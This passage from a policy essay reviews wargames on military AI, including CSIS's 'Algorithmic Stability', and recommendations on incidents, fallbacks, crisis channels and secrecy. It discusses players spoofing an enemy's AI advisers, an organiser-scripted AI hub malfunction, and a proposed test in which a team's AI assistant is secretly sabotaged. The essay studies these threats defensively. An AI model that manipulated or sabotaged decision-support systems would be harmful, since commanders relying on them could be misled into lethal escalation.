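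Keating played a senior Chinese officer in a 2025 game at Stanford's Hoover Institution. His team switched on an AI hub that coordinated the fleet's defences, on condition that people approved each shot. In the organisers' script, the hub malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans. All the groups kept requiring human approval even as the crisis worsened. The players were cautious, but because the malfunction was scripted, the game provides little evidence of how often human approval would fail.

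An attack on military AI was among the players' options in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Its 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, advised the fictional Green State. One randomly chosen group knew how far the rival Purple State had adopted AI, while the other group knew only that it had some. The organisers had fixed Purple's moves in advance:

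1. Purple confronted Orange State, Green's ally, in a dispute over waters. Players chose diplomatic, economic, military or information measures.
2. Purple's missiles hit two Orange bases and killed four Green advisers. Players chose a military response and which part of Purple's network of sensors, software and weapons to attack.
3. Purple struck widely, hitting Green's intelligence satellites and early-warning radars. Players chose another response.

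Players who knew about Purple's AI discussed spoofing the software that advised its leaders. They hoped this would slow the crisis and make rapid retaliation harder. They were warier of attacking data centres, which often stand near civilian power and telecommunications equipment. The other group leaned towards striking weapons, and some members worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its models giving advice based on old information.

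Experienced officials could thus see fooling an enemy's AI as a way to calm a crisis. The enemy might see it as preparation for a larger attack, but the game couldn't test that because nobody played Purple, the enemy.

CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in their choice of targets or their estimates of nuclear risk. With so few players, this is weak evidence that no difference exists. If 5 of 15 players in one group and 9 of 15 in the other had chosen a risky option, the gap would not have been statistically significant.

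The only significant result was that players who knew less about Purple's AI chose a stronger conventional response in the last round. This could be due to chance, because CSIS made at least six comparisons. Even if knowledge of Purple's AI had no effect, six independent tests would have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁶).

None of these games included an enemy who manipulated an AI adviser that the players relied on. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in a CIA journal, describes games in which intelligence officers use AI assistants. Such games would be a natural setting for this test. Organisers could sabotage the assistant for half the teams and give the other teams' assistant an ordinary fault with the same symptoms. They could then record what each team blamed, how long it took to decide and what it did next.

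### Recommendations and their reasoning

RAND Europe recommends that allies share information about incidents and review each serious one. Allies that use the same software could compare failures. If the software failed in three countries after the same update, including one not involved in the crisis, a bad update would seem more likely than an attack on one headquarters, although someone might have sabotaged the supplier. Over time, shared records could also help allies estimate how many failures result from sabotage. But each shared report exposes a weakness to more people.

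Both studies call for fallback systems. A staff that can still see and communicate after a system fails has less need to decide at once who caused the failure. Kunertova wants forces to rehearse with their backups and to train with ambiguous data and manipulated inputs, so that troops learn to question the software's output. But a backup that draws on the same corrupted data would be useless, and people who seldom work without the software may lose the ability to do so.

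Kunertova also suggests giving commanders authority in advance to respond when time is short, so that NATO isn't paralysed while its members confer. This could make mistaken blame more dangerous, because a commander might act before anybody has found the cause. Limiting the authority to physical attacks would reduce that risk.

RAND Europe also wants communication channels with rivals. A government whose weapon had misfired could say so before the other side retaliated. Channels are less useful to a government that suspects sabotage, because a rival would deny it whether guilty or not. Kunertova expects attackers to claim that deliberate acts were accidents. Sharing logs might support an honest explanation, but it could also expose how the system works.

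Such channels take time to build. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, five years of unofficial talks helped bring about the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the power to decide to launch a nuclear war. The agreement leaves that decision to humans, but a leader could still make it on the basis of corrupted information.

The studies conflict most clearly over secrecy. RAND Europe recommends clear red lines, so that rivals know which attacks would bring a serious response. Kunertova advises NATO to warn of serious consequences without disclosing exact thresholds, and to keep its AI opaque so that attackers can't predict what an attack would achieve. The CSIS result is some evidence against opacity, because players responded more forcefully when they didn't understand their rival's AI. But those players didn't know how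 Purple used AI in its decisions. A government could disclose how it uses AI in its own decisions, and which systems also serve its nuclear forces, without revealing anything that would help an attacker fool the models.
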